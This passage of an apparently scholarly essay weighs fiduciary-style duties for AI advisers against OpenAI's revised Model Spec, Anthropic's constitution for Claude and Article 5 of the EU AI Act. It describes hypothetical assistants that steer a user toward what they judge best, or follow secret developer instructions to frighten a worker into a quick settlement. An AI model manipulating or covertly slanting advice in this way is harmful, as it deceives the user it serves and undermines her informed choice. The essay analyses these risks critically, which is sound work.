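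Loyalty would still secure only part of joint deliberation. It protects the user's ends, and a duty of candour would help with selection. But the law considers a trustee a model of loyalty even though the beneficiary may have no say in how he manages the money. A perfectly loyal assistant could work out what was best for the employee and steer her into it, as Shaffer and Cochran's guru would. A fiduciary rule for advisers would therefore need something like informed consent, which requires the person to understand the choice and make it.

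### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

For now, the rules closest to these duties are the companies' own. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

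Several of the new rules in OpenAI's revised Model Spec match the remedies above. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a model should briefly show the important trade-offs between reasonable approaches if it has reason to think the user would want to compare them. It should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred about her, and it should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

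The site also gives the example of a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and who now wants a lava cake. Placing the order at once breaks the rule because it ignores the earlier request, and a flat refusal also breaks it because it gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, a good small example of joint deliberation, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

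*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's passage that deals most directly with direction. A model may raise consequences that a user has overlooked, such as the regret that could follow an angry email. It must not treat its forecast of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative doctor could work under that rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The lava cake example is open to this criticism. It would be more useful to know what a model should do when the employee, who said in March that she must learn to stand up for herself, asks in June for help with accepting the first offer.

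Two gaps concern selection. The first is that, by Mowshowitz's account, models following the Spec should work personal context into a reply silently or naturally when they can, which may hide assumptions the employee would want to correct. The second involves developers, the companies that build their own products on OpenAI's model. Models should approach questions objectively by default and should not guess at a slant the user would like, but Newsroom America reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Under the October 2025 version, models had to keep developers' instructions private by default. They also could not quietly apply those instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless the developer had explicitly marked them as confidential. Under that exception, the career transition assistant could have favoured quick settlements without telling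 the employee.

In March 2026, OpenAI defended giving users and developers so much control by arguing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. This is a fair defence of letting users decide, but it is less convincing for developers, because a developer's freedom to slant a model's answers can reduce the user's freedom.

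Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values to imposing strict rules, which it keeps mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Under the constitution, Claude should change minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. This is close to the test suggested earlier for warmth and for personal knowledge, which is whether the influence would last if the adviser explained it.

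Anthropic concedes that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. An outsider can more easily count how often a model breaks a rule about stating trade-offs than how often it shows poor judgement. The constitution also gives users nothing to enforce. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, Anthropic frames the 84-page text as a legal and philosophical charter. But it offers users no equivalent of the disciplinary body to which a client can report a lawyer for breaking the profession's rules.

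OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the companies are aiming for, but finding out what the employee would get requires sending her question to the models and reading the answers.

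### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim at, or result in, materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

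A worker in Lyon might receive the same letter. If her former employer supplied an assistant with secret instructions to frighten her into signing, and she gave up a valuable claim, the ban might well apply. The clause on vulnerability might also apply if the assistant exploited the fact that she was running out of money.

The directing reply would almost certainly be lawful, because it contains no falsehood and nobody designed it to manipulate her. The Act does not require an assistant to ask about her aims, say which option it favours or mention that she could take more time. It also does little for someone who defers to sound advice without weighing it, since she has suffered no harm. The ban would also be hard to apply to a slight slant that changes one decision in a hundred, because such a slant hardly impairs any single person's judgement.

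The worker would also have to prove that she would have decided differently without the technique, and she cannot do that from her transcript. A regulator could get better evidence by using the method of the persuasion experiments, randomly assigning people to either the suspect assistant or one without the hidden instruction and comparing how many in each group sign.
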